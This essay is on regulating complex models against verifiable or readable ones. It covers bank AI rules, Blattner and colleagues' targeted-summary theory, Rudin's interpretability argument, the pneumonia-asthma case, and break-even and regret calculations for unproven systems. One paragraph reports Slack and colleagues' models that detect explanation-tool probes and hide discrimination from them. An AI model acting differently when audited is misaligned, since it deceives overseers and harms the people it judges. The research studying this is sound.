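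Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers they refuse all the data used in the decision, and let them correct mistakes. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A bank could comply with the data requirement by listing 500 inputs, without knowing how its model combined them.

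The rules on model risk have loosened more. On 17 April 2026 three federal bank regulators replaced the guidance that had shaped banks' practice since 2011. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the older documents they also rescinded, including 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which contains the replacement, treats complexity as a source of risk but doesn't call for simple models. If a model's theory is hard to evaluate, a bank can instead measure the model's interpretability or compare it with other models. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

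How much freedom this gives banks depends on the examiners. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that the Government Accountability Office judged the 2011 guidance to be, in effect, a rule, and predicts that examiners will keep asking similar questions.

In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for banks' use of AI, which it calls "super intelligence", following an executive order. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework creates no new requirements and leaves banks' legal duties unchanged. Explainability is one of several factors a bank may consider when it classifies a system's risk, as is whether a decision can be reversed. Such guidance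 isn't binding, but banks usually follow it closely, as Schroeder (2026) noted in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*. The advocacy group Better Markets objected that the OCC ignored the danger of algorithms refusing credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

These federal rules don't ban complex models, but they seem to have slowed their use. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which draws on discussions with large banks, reports that lenders adopted machine learning more slowly for credit decisions than for uses such as fraud detection. It attributes this to a mix of regulatory and technical considerations, including refusal notices and model-risk rules, which it describes as significant for banks.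 This delay may hurt people with little credit history. About 12.5 percent of US adults lacked enough data for the most common credit scores in 2020, and FinRegLab considers machine learning particularly promising for assessing people like them. The banks involved have an interest in lighter rules, but even so, the framework describes the difficulties as "not insurmountable".

### A regulator who sees only a summary

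Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) asked in *Unpacking the Black Box* whether a regulator should insist on simple models at all. In their theory, a lender builds a model that predicts each applicant's chance of repaying. The regulator wants somewhat different predictions, perhaps because she cares more than the lender does about a recession or about equal treatment of groups. The model is too complex for her to understand in full, so she sees only the straight-line formula that best fits its predictions using a few chosen variables.

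She has two options:

- Require a simple model that uses only a few variables. She can understand it completely, so in effect she chooses it herself.
- Allow any model, but dictate what its summary must look like. The lender then follows her instructions on the summarised part and does as it likes with the rest.

The second option resembles the multitask problem, in which an employer can measure only some of a worker's duties. Here, though, the regulator can choose what to measure.

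Let L(x) be the lender's ideal prediction for an applicant with characteristics x, and R(x) the regulator's. Let A be the variables in the summary and B the variables in the simple model. Theorem 1 states that, when the two sides want different predictions for the same applicants, the regulator does better by allowing complex models if and only if

min over β of E[(L(x) − R(x) − β·x_A)²] < min over β of E[(R(x) − β·x_B)²].

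E means the average over applicants, and β is the weights in the best-fitting formula. The left side measures how much of the disagreement between lender and regulator the summary misses. The right side measures how much of the regulator's ideal model a simple model would miss. Complex models therefore do better when the disagreement is easier to summarise than the ideal model. The condition usually holds if the lender and regulator mostly agree and good prediction requires a complex model. It can fail if they disagree a lot, or if a short formula already predicts almost as well as any other model.

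Sometimes the two sides agree on the right prediction for every individual but care about different populations. For example, a hospital's patients may be older than those a vendor used to develop its software. Here the theorem favours complex models outright, because they can be right about each kind of patient without the compromises a simple model has to make. This assumes that the vendor has plenty of data on every kind of patient the hospital sees.

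### An example with two variables

Blattner and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a lender that knows two things about each applicant: whether they have defaulted before, and whether they have a home-equity line of credit, which is secured on a house. The credit line suggests that someone is reliable in good times, but it is a warning sign in a downturn.

In an invented example of this choice, half of applicants have a past default and 30 percent have a credit line, independently of each other. On average, the lender puts an applicant's chance of repayment at 80 percent, and the more cautious regulator puts it at 75 percent. The lender thinks a credit line raises that chance by an average of 4 percentage points, while the regulator thinks a credit line lowers it by the same amount. They agree about the effect of past defaults, including that a past default lowers the chance more for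 people with a credit line. The size of that extra reduction is called the interaction.

The table shows the typical gap, in percentage points, between the lender's predictions and the regulator's ideal, measured as the square root of the average squared difference.

| Rule | Interaction of 20 points | Interaction of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Simple model using past default only | 4.9 | 2.9 |
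| Any model, with a summary based on past default | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Any model, with a summary based on the credit line | 0 | 0 |

A summary based on past default lets the regulator correct the average prediction, but the lender still counts the credit line in the applicant's favor. The simple model avoids that mistake by ignoring the credit line, so it also misses the interaction. The regulator should allow the complex model when the interaction is 20 points, because missing it is then worse than the lender's mistake, and require the simple model when the interaction is 10 points.

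The last row shows a better choice than either. The two sides disagree only about the average and the credit line, so a summary based on the credit line lets the regulator correct everything she objects to. Blattner and colleagues call this a targeted explainer. Explainers usually summarise whatever best describes the model's overall behaviour. Here that would probably be past default, but the regulator does not object to how the lender treats past defaults.

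### The test on credit files

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 US credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained models on 80 percent of the files to predict, from 518 variables, whether each person would default within two years, and measured the results on the rest. The complex model used boosted trees, a method that adds together many small decision trees. The simple models and the summaries each used five variables.

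In the first test, the regulator wanted smaller differences between the predictions for minority applicants and those for everyone else. The models' inputs did not include minority status, which the researchers had inferred from names and addresses. The table assumes that the lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 85 percent. The last column, calculated from the published errors, gives the share of the variation in repayment that each model explains.

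| Model | Approval gap, in percentage points | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no rule | 4.5 | 28% |
| Complex, general summary | 0.9 | 21% |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.04 | 21% |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.8 | 15% |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 12% |

(The article's introduction puts the simple model's reduction in the gap at only 1.0 points, but its results show the gap falling to 1.0.)

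The targeted summary nearly eliminated the gap, and the resulting model predicted better than either simple model. It did so because it included average card limits and whether people paid off their cards. These variables are more closely related to differences between groups in access to credit than the signs of past trouble that the general summary relied on, such as the share of a person's accounts that had ever been overdue.

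Simple models still achieved much of what the regulator wanted, removing more than half of the gap. Their main drawback was lower accuracy. The targeted summary also had a drawback, since the lender gave up about a quarter of the variation it could otherwise have explained.

In the second test, the regulator cared only about a recession. With a targeted summary, the complex model approved 63 percent of the people who would default in the recession and 94 percent of those who would repay. The regulator's preferred simple model approved 68 percent and 92 percent, so it was worse on both counts. However, the recession was artificial, because the researchers assumed that 50,000 people recently refused a card would all default in bad times and all repay in good ones.

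### How far the result reaches

These results come from one set of American credit files, and the main sample contains only people a lender had already approved. The regulator in the theory also knows exactly what she wants. To choose the right weights for the summary, she must work out her own ideal model from the same data as the lender, which few regulators could do. A regulator's aims may also change. The CFPB proposed in 2025 to stop objecting to unequal effects, and if it does, it will have no use for a summary designed to find them.

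A more serious limit is that the theory assumes an honest lender, one that wants accurate predictions and so puts its best estimates in the part of the model that the regulator can't see. A lender that wanted to refuse minority applicants could meet every condition on the summary and use the unseen part to discriminate. Slack and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, demonstrated a related trick on two popular explanation tools that probe a model with artificial cases. They built models that detected the artificial cases and made unbiased predictions for them, while discriminating against real people. Blattner and colleagues' summary uses real applicants, which defeats this trick but not all others.

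The loss of accuracy also depends on how a rule defines "simple." Blattner and colleagues report that an ordinary linear model, apparently using all 518 variables, explained 26 percent of the variation, compared with 28 percent for boosted trees. Most of the simple models' loss therefore came from discarding 513 variables, and very little from using a linear formula. The researchers found similar results with 10 and 20 variables, though these are still far fewer than 518. For this lender, requiring a model to add up separate effects would have reduced accuracy only slightly, while limiting it to five variables would have reduced accuracy a lot.

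A model that adds up separate effects can still be unreadable. In one of the study's own regressions, two variables recorded whether particular details of a person's latest premium card were missing. Both had the same correlation with default, yet one had a weight of about 9.5 and the other about −9.5. These weights nearly cancel out when both details are missing, but anyone who read only one of them would think that variable was the most important fact in the file.

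### The case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* that regulators often don't have to give up accuracy to get a model people can understand. On tabular data, where each column already means something, such as age or income, readable models often predict as well as opaque ones after some careful work on the data. In one of Rudin's examples, a short list of rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts have used.

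Rudin argues on theoretical grounds that when data are noisy, many quite different models usually predict almost equally well, and that if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be readable. This argument makes a readable model plausible but doesn't guarantee one for any given problem. It is also less helpful with images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself.

Rudin also distrusts explanations added to an opaque model afterwards. If a simple explanation agrees with the model for 90 percent of applicants, it is wrong about the other 10 percent, and nobody can easily tell which ones. If it agreed for everyone, the lender could use the explanation instead of the model. Blattner and colleagues would reply that a summary is useful if it captures what the regulator and the lender disagree about, even if it isn't faithful everywhere.

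In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a public challenge to explain a model of credit risk. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Rudin and colleagues, 2018) describes a readable model entered in the challenge and reports that it was as accurate as neural networks on the same data.

Broader comparisons mostly support Rudin. Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 medical studies in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models*. Among the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, machine learning had no advantage on average. It did better in the comparisons with a high risk of bias, which suggests that some of its reputation comes from weak studies. A logistic regression model isn't always easy to understand, but it is much easier than a neural network.

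In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 tabular datasets. An additive model fits one curve for each variable and adds up the results, so a reader can inspect the effect of age, for instance, on a single graph. After tuning all the methods thoroughly, the researchers found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

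Newer opaque systems may again outperform readable ones. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) describes TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial datasets. TabPFN beat carefully tuned boosted trees on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Readable models that match boosted trees may not match TabPFN's successors, so a regulator can't rely indefinitely on a comparison from 2019, or even 2025.

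Rudin proposes that anyone who sells an opaque model for important decisions should have to report how accurate a readable alternative would be. This would keep the comparison between the two up to date and let a regulator see how much accuracy each product would lose if it were readable. Sellers might not try hard to build a good alternative, so someone else would need to be able to build and test one too.

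### Pneumonia and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) recounts the best-known case for readable models. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate model, a neural network, scored 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while logistic regression scored 0.77.

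Another model produced rules that people could read, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

A model that accurately predicts pneumonia deaths can still lead a hospital to send home patients who need intensive care. In a hypothetical example, 11 percent of all pneumonia patients die, but only 5 percent of those with asthma die, because they receive intensive care. Without it, 20 percent of the asthma patients would die. A model trained on the hospital's records learns the 5 percent figure and rates these patients as low-risk. Every test on past records confirms the prediction, because almost all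 the asthma patients in them received intensive care. If the hospital then used the model to decide who could go home, there would be 15 extra deaths for every 100 asthma patients it sent home.

The neural network had learned from the same data, so it had probably picked up the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected it for asthma, but they couldn't know what else it had learned that didn't appear in the readable rules. They judged the network too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

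Legibility made patients safer here because the accuracy score measured the wrong thing. The network was better at predicting who would die under the treatment hospitals already gave, but hospitals needed to know who would die without it. Nobody had measured whether the network was better at that, so rejecting it wasn't clearly a choice of a weaker system over a stronger one. Credit records can mislead in a similar way, since lenders see repayments only from people they approved.

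Logistic regression would have learned the asthma pattern too, but it gives asthma a visible weight, which a doctor can question and change. Caruana and colleagues later returned to the pneumonia data with a more flexible additive model that also let some pairs of variables interact. It scored 0.857, slightly better than an opaque random forest at 0.846. It had learned the asthma pattern, and had also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as being at lower risk. Doctors could remove or redraw those parts of the model without retraining the rest.

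The model that exposed the fault worked as a test of the data, though the researchers were planning to use a different one. A hospital could run the same test even if it meant to use an opaque model in the end. The test would catch faults that both models share, but not those that only the opaque one has.

Readers also have to recognise a fault when they see it. The problem with the asthma rule was obvious to doctors, but a strange weight on one of 518 credit variables might not be obvious to anyone. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes than those who couldn't, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Most participants were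 not property experts, so a doctor checking a pneumonia model might do much better.

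## When choosing the verifiable system lowers net safety

Demanding proof can make people safer or less safe, depending on how likely the unproven system is to be bad, how bad it could be, and what people would use instead. Requiring a readable model protected pneumonia patients with asthma, but known flaws stayed in use because cryptographic modules had to be validated.

### The break-even point

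V causes 10 serious harms per 100,000 uses. Suppose C causes 6 if its developer is right and 60 if the developer is wrong, and let q be the probability that the developer is wrong. C's expected harm is then

6(1 − q) + 60q = 6 + 54q.

C is better than V if C's expected harm is below 10, so q must be below 4/54, or about 7.4 percent. If q is 5 percent, C's expected harm is 8.7, and a rule that requires V causes 1.3 more serious harms to patients per 100,000. If q is 20 percent, C's expected harm is 16.8, and the same rule prevents 6.8 serious harms per 100,000.

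More generally, if V causes v harms, and C causes g in the good case and b in the bad case, the break-even probability is

q* = (v − g)/(b − g).

Patients avoid 4 harms if the developer is right and suffer 50 more if the developer is wrong, so the developer has to be at least 12.5 times as likely to be right as wrong. Being 90 percent sure isn't enough. This threshold is sensitive to the worst case, however. If C could cause at most 30 harms, like System D, the break-even probability of the developer being wrong would be 16.7 percent.

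### What people would use instead

This calculation assumes that V can do everything C does, but a verifiable system may be narrower, because a developer can prove only what it has tested. Suppose V's approval covers 60 percent of prescriptions and pharmacists check the rest by hand. The rest are harder, and hand checks leave 20 serious harms per 100,000. Expected harm under V is now 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 per 100,000, so C is better if q is below 8/54, or about 14.8 percent. The regulator should therefore tolerate twice as much doubt about C as when V covered every prescription.

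A regulator who can approve systems for particular uses has the safer option of approving V for the prescriptions it covers and C for the others. If C's harm rate is the same for every prescription, C is safer than the hand checks whenever q is below 14/54, or about 26 percent. At a q of 10 percent, expected harm is about 10.6 with this combination, compared with 11.4 for C alone and 14 for V with hand checks.

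American regulators have often lacked the legal power to make this comparison. *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (Huber, 1983) describes two kinds of rule. For old risks, such as coal smoke, an agency typically sets standards and has to show that a danger exists. For new ones, such as food additives, the maker has to prove safety before selling the product, and the agency can refuse approval just because it doesn't know enough. These rules therefore favor old products. Huber objected that most new products replace old ones, so the effect of a ban "depends entirely on what is left behind".

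One of Huber's examples was the sweetener aspartame, which the FDA approved after a ten-year delay. Saccharin was already on sale under a special act of Congress, although scientists suspected that it carried some risk. The FDA could not lawfully have approved aspartame just because it was safer than saccharin. In another case, the agency banned bottles made of a plastic that leached small amounts of a carcinogen. Exploding glass bottles had injured tens of thousands of Americans a year before plastic ones arrived, but the FDA had no power to weigh those injuries against the cancer risk. Huber does not estimate how many cancers the plastic would have caused, so it is not certain that the ban did harm.

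Huber thought that Congress accepted this double standard because consumers don't know what they have lost when a product never appears. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion article about the FDA, argues similarly that newspapers can name the victims of a bad drug the agency approved, but nobody can identify the people a rejected drug would have saved. An agency that wants to avoid blame will therefore demand more proof than the break-even calculation supports.

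Huber proposed that a single agency should regulate all products that can replace one another and compare their risks. This would put v, the harm from whatever remains in use, back into the decision. But Huber also claimed that new technologies are "almost uniformly safer" than the ones they replace, which amounts to assuming that q is small. A regulator can accept the proposal without making that assumption.

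### Changing one assumption at a time

The table returns to the case in which V covers every prescription. Each row changes one assumption.

| Change to the example | Break-even q | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | – |
| C causes 600 harms in the bad case, not 60 | 0.7% | V |
| Harm in the bad case counts double because it strikes everywhere at once | 3.5% | V |
| The regulator can try C on 100,000 of the next million prescriptions | 44% | C |
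| One in ten certificates like V's is false, and those systems cause 50 harms | 14.8% | C |
| People can catch and reverse two of V's ten harmful mistakes, but none of C's | 3.7% | V |

**Catastrophic or irreversible harm.** As the bad case gets worse, the break-even probability falls almost in proportion. If C could cause 6,000 harms, the regulator would need to be more than 99.9 percent sure that it won't, and no ordinary trial gives that much confidence. Irreversible harm also can't be corrected. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) points out that nearly all machine learning theory assumes a learner can recover from any error. The argument reverses if the catastrophe comes from doing without C. A patient with an untreatable fatal disease has little to lose from an unproven system that might help.

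**One error repeated across many users.** Suppose 100 hospitals each check 100,000 prescriptions, and q is 5 percent. If they all use C, there is a 95 percent chance of 600 harms and a 5 percent chance of 6,000. If each hospital uses a different unproven system with the same odds, about five will probably get a bad one. Either way, the expected total is 870 harms, compared with 1,000 for V. Repetition is therefore a reason to choose V only if 6,000 harms at once are more than ten times as bad as 600, perhaps because they overwhelm emergency departments, or if the hospitals were relying on one another's systems as a check.

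That kind of check may help very little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of one language model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters, because they tended to make the same mistakes, and that the group was no more accurate than one copy working alone. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared algorithm can leave society worse off even if each user has good reason to choose it. It is harder to say how far different models agree too much, since *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the answer depends on what one counts as independence. A rule that approves only V also puts every hospital on the same system, so any new fault in V will reach them all, even if its average harm is well established.

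**Learning from a limited release.** In the table, the regulator tries C on the first 100,000 prescriptions. It would expect about 6 harms if the developer's claim is true and about 60 if it is false, so it could easily tell which is the case. The regulator then uses the better system for the other 900,000. If q is 20 percent, the expected total is 78 harms, compared with 100 for V throughout and 168 for C throughout. The trial is still worthwhile if q is 40 percent, because a mistake affects only a tenth of the prescriptions while a success benefits nearly all of them. It would be much less useful if the harms took years to appear, or if the bad case were only slightly worse than V.

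A regulator can also control how fast a release grows. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a firm that learns about a technology both by expanding its use and by waiting, and that can't reverse an expansion. The firm may know more than the regulator and care less about the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from a cap on growth that she adjusts as evidence comes in. If the firm expands more slowly than the cap allows, it sees value in waiting for possible bad news, and society benefits from that caution too. The cap protects the regulator from the firm's motives, but she sets it by working out how fast she would expand the technology herself, using her own estimate of the danger, so it doesn't protect her if q is badly wrong.

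Faked evidence can strengthen or weaken the case for V, depending on whose evidence is false. If C's developer can fake its internal tests, those tests should do little to lower the regulator's estimate of q, which favours V. But V's certificate may also be false. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) cites a 2009 study by Edelman, who found that websites with a particular trust certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one. Dishonest sites had more to gain from the certificate, and the certification process evidently didn't exclude them. If a regime's certificates are that poor, the regulator can't treat V's 10 as proven.

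**Appeal and repair.** *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) notes that European data protection law gives people rights to an explanation and to human intervention in automated decisions. Readable reasons make a mistake easier to challenge, as with refused borrowers, and they let a pharmacist see that a system has misread a dose. If V is the legible system, this lowers its effective harm and makes C less attractive. But if V's rate of 10 came from hospitals where pharmacists were already catching its mistakes, the rate includes this benefit, and the regulator should not count it again. Readable reasons also help less with repair if the rule freezes the approved version. If C gives readable reasons and V has only a long record, the adjustment favours C.

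### Setting the standard by the severity of the disease

Drug regulators face the same choice, with much better data. In a conventional trial, they fix the chance of approving a drug that doesn't work, usually at 2.5 percent, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what that chance should be to minimise harm to patients. They arrived at 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer, about ten times the usual standard, and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer, stricter than usual.

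*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version, sets out the method. Approving a useless drug exposes each patient to side effects, which Montazerhodjat and Lo score at 0.07 on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). Rejecting a drug that works leaves each patient with the untreated disease, whose severity they calculate from American data on deaths and disability. They assume that half the drugs tested work. They then choose the trial size and pass mark together, and also count the harm to trial participants who get a useless drug and to everyone who waits for a good one.

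| Disease | Severity | Best false-approval rate | Break-even chance that the drug is useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 91% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 88% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 79% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 59% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 42% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 42% |

The last column, calculated from their figures, is the equivalent of q* for V and C. Once a trial is over, approval does more good than harm if the chance that the drug is useless is below severity/(severity + 0.07). This threshold describes a borderline drug, whereas the false-approval rate describes all useless drugs together. At the false-approval rate for pancreatic cancer, about 22 percent of approved drugs would be useless, compared with about 1 percent for prostate cancer.

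The figures for severe diseases are probably too generous. The model counts the whole burden of a disease as the harm of rejecting an effective drug, as if every such drug were a cure. If a drug for pancreatic cancer removed only a tenth of the burden, the harm of rejecting it would be about 0.07. In Montazerhodjat and Lo's results, the best false-approval rate for a rare form of pneumonia with a severity of 0.07 is 4.5 percent. Using the same side-effect score for every drug is also crude. But the main conclusion still holds, because a single standard of proof can't be right both for patients who have good alternatives and for those who have none.

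The severity scores also reflect existing treatments, so prostate cancer scores low partly because doctors can already treat it. The scores thus quantify Huber's comparison. An AI regulator could likewise ask for less proof where the current alternative is very bad, and more where V already works well.

The FDA has not adopted this approach as its general rule. In January 2026 it issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. According to the blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), the first design method in the draft still fixes the false-approval rate. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) adds that companies that want the extra flexibility must plan and document the trial to a higher standard.

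### The case for strict proof

All these calculations need a value for q, and C's developer is best placed to supply one. But the developer can't prove q any more than it can prove C's rate of harm. If the regulator announces that it will approve any system with a q below 7.4 percent, every developer will report a value below that.

Some firms that claim a low risk will believe it. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the report on the 1986 Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so a regulator who had accepted the managers' figure would have underestimated the risk by a factor of more than 1,000, even if nobody had lied. Firms may also undercount harm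 to outsiders, as *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) shows in a model of cyber risk.

Worse, q depends on the rule the regulator adopts. Suppose 1 in 20 applicants is currently bad, so an unproven system has an expected harm of 8.7. On that basis, the regulator decides to accept developers' claims. Careless developers hear of this and apply, until 1 in 5 applicants is bad. The original estimate was correct when it was made, but acting on it raised the expected harm to 16.8, and patients would have been better off with V.

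*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows that a market can collapse when buyers can't verify quality. Suppose used cars are worth between £0 and £2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. Only the owners know what each car is worth. At a price of £1,000, owners offer only cars worth less than that to them. These cars are worth an average of £500 to their owners and £750 to buyers, so nobody pays £1,000. If the price drops to £750, owners withdraw the best of these cars, and the average value to buyers drops to about £560. The same thing happens at any price, so no cars sell, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest trade it drives out as well as the losses of people who are cheated.

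Medicine once had a market of this kind. *Pharmaceutical Lemons* (Katz, 2007) describes how nineteenth-century makers sold useless and often poisonous remedies for almost any illness. The maker of the Carbolic Smoke Ball promised £100 to anyone who used it as directed and still caught influenza. After an English court made the company pay, the company doubled the reward and added eighteen ailments to the list. The few makers with effective medicines had no good way to stand out. Since 1962, the United States has required drugs to be approved for both safety and effectiveness. Katz argues that strict approval certifies good drugs and so makes them more valuable, which may encourage innovation despite the cost and delay. *Certified Safe* (2024) defends approval rules for the most advanced AI systems on similar grounds, because developers volunteer little safety information.

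Requiring strict proof can also deter bad applicants. Suppose a company knows that its drug is useless, a trial costs $200 million, and approval would be worth $5 billion. The company profits on average from running the trial if the chance of a false approval is above 4 percent. If approval would be worth only $1 billion, the chance must be above 20 percent. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024), which uses the same trial cost estimate, suggests that the FDA might relax its standard for less lucrative drugs. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) takes a similar approach and cautions that this assumes a company earns the full reward even for a useless drug. AI developers can often repeat a benchmark test for very little money, so a pass mark that deters companies with useless drugs might not deter the developer of System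 D.

Experimental evidence on AI markets supports the worry about buyers, though not the complete collapse in Akerlof's example. Erlei and colleagues gave participants three kinds of task and a pool of ten AI systems they could delegate decisions to. Without information about quality, people used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. Showing each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, helped people avoid bad systems, and the improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in their number. The benefit shrank when bad systems dominated the pool. In another test with full information, participants delegated only about 58 percent of predictions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time.

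The lemons argument is a strong reason not to take C's developer at its word, but it doesn't establish how much proof the regulator should require or that every use should face the same standard. Katz presents the certification benefit as one more factor to weigh among the costs and benefits of drug regulation, not as a defence of every existing requirement. If a rule is so strict that C can never pass, good developers leave the market just as they do when buyers can't recognise them.

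### When nobody can estimate q

A regulator with no idea of q may still be able to say that C's harm lies between 6 and 60. Huber's argument that "you cannot rationally control what you cannot measure" is therefore too quick a dismissal of the objection that some risks are unmeasurable.

If she looks only at the worst case, she will choose V, because its worst case is 10 and C's is 60, even if C might eliminate harm altogether. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, recommends a rule that also counts missed benefits. The regret of a decision is how much worse it turns out than the best decision would have been. Under this rule, the regulator chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. She can also divide patients between the two systems.

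| Decision | Regret if C causes 6 | Regret if C causes 60 |
|---|---|---|
| V for everyone | 4 | 0 |
| C for everyone | 0 | 50 |
| C for 7.4% of prescriptions, V for the rest | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The best share for C is (v − g)/(b − g), the same formula as the break-even probability. With hand checks on 40 percent of prescriptions, the share rises to 14.8 percent. Calculating this share no longer requires an estimate of q, but the immediate benefit is small, since the largest regret falls only from 4 to 3.7.

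Most of the benefit comes from what the regulator learns. A health service with 1.35 million prescriptions a year would send about 100,000 to C. If C caused 6 harms, the regulator could use the confidence interval from the earlier trial example, about 2 to 13, as the new range. C's share would then be (10 − 2)/(13 − 2), or about 73 percent. If C went on to cause 18 harms in 300,000 uses, the top of the range would fall to 9.5, and everyone would move to C. Manski calls this adaptive diversification and contrasts it with the usual procedure, in which nobody outside a trial receives a new treatment until it passes a fixed statistical test. A confidence interval isn't a firm limit, so a cautious regulator would move more slowly.

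The method also has an ethical drawback, because patients with the same needs get different systems. Each has the same chance of getting C, but some will be worse off than others. Manski points out that societies accept this in clinical trials and random tax audits, though they usually insist on treating people in the same situation equally.

Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, finds that the method always recommends a split when the better policy is unclear, unless there are large fixed costs or ethical objections to dividing people. But some harms can't be limited to one group. Manski's example is carbon emissions, which affect the whole planet wherever they occur. Similarly, if an AI system could help someone release a dangerous virus, allowing it in 7 percent of hospitals would not confine the harm to 7 percent of patients. The regulator then has to choose all or nothing,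 and she should choose V because its possible regret is 4, compared with 50 for rejecting it.

She also needs a worst-case estimate she can defend. If opponents persuade her that C might cause 6,000 harms, its share falls below 0.1 percent. The dispute then shifts from q to b, which developers have just as much reason to understate.

Finally, the formula covers only one unproven system. Suppose C and D both apply, each could cause either 6 harms or 60, and each receives 3 percent of prescriptions. If C is good and D is bad, overall harm is about 11.4, a regret of 5.4 compared with using C for everyone. Keeping V for everyone would have left a regret of 4. With two or more such applicants, the smallest possible regret comes from giving them no prescriptions. A regulator who can't tell C from D should therefore keep V, unless she can try both on a small scale and get results soon enough to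 help later patients.

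## Forms of evidence that could correct the bias

To do better than keeping V, a regulator needs evidence that only the developer of a safe system can supply. Several kinds of evidence could meet this requirement without making C simpler or less accurate, but none works for every harm.

### Counting harms in use

The most direct way to learn how much harm C does is to let people use it and count the harmful incidents. The rarer the harm, the more use this takes. A short calculation shows how much use is needed in the best case, where no harm occurs.

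Let p be the chance of harm in a single use, and assume that one use has no effect on the next. The chance of getting through n uses without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would be only 5 percent likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

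p ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1 percent after 300 uses without harm. Showing that C does no worse than V, which causes 10 serious harms per 100,000 uses, would take 30,000 uses of C without a serious harm.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. To measure the death rate to within 20 percent, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

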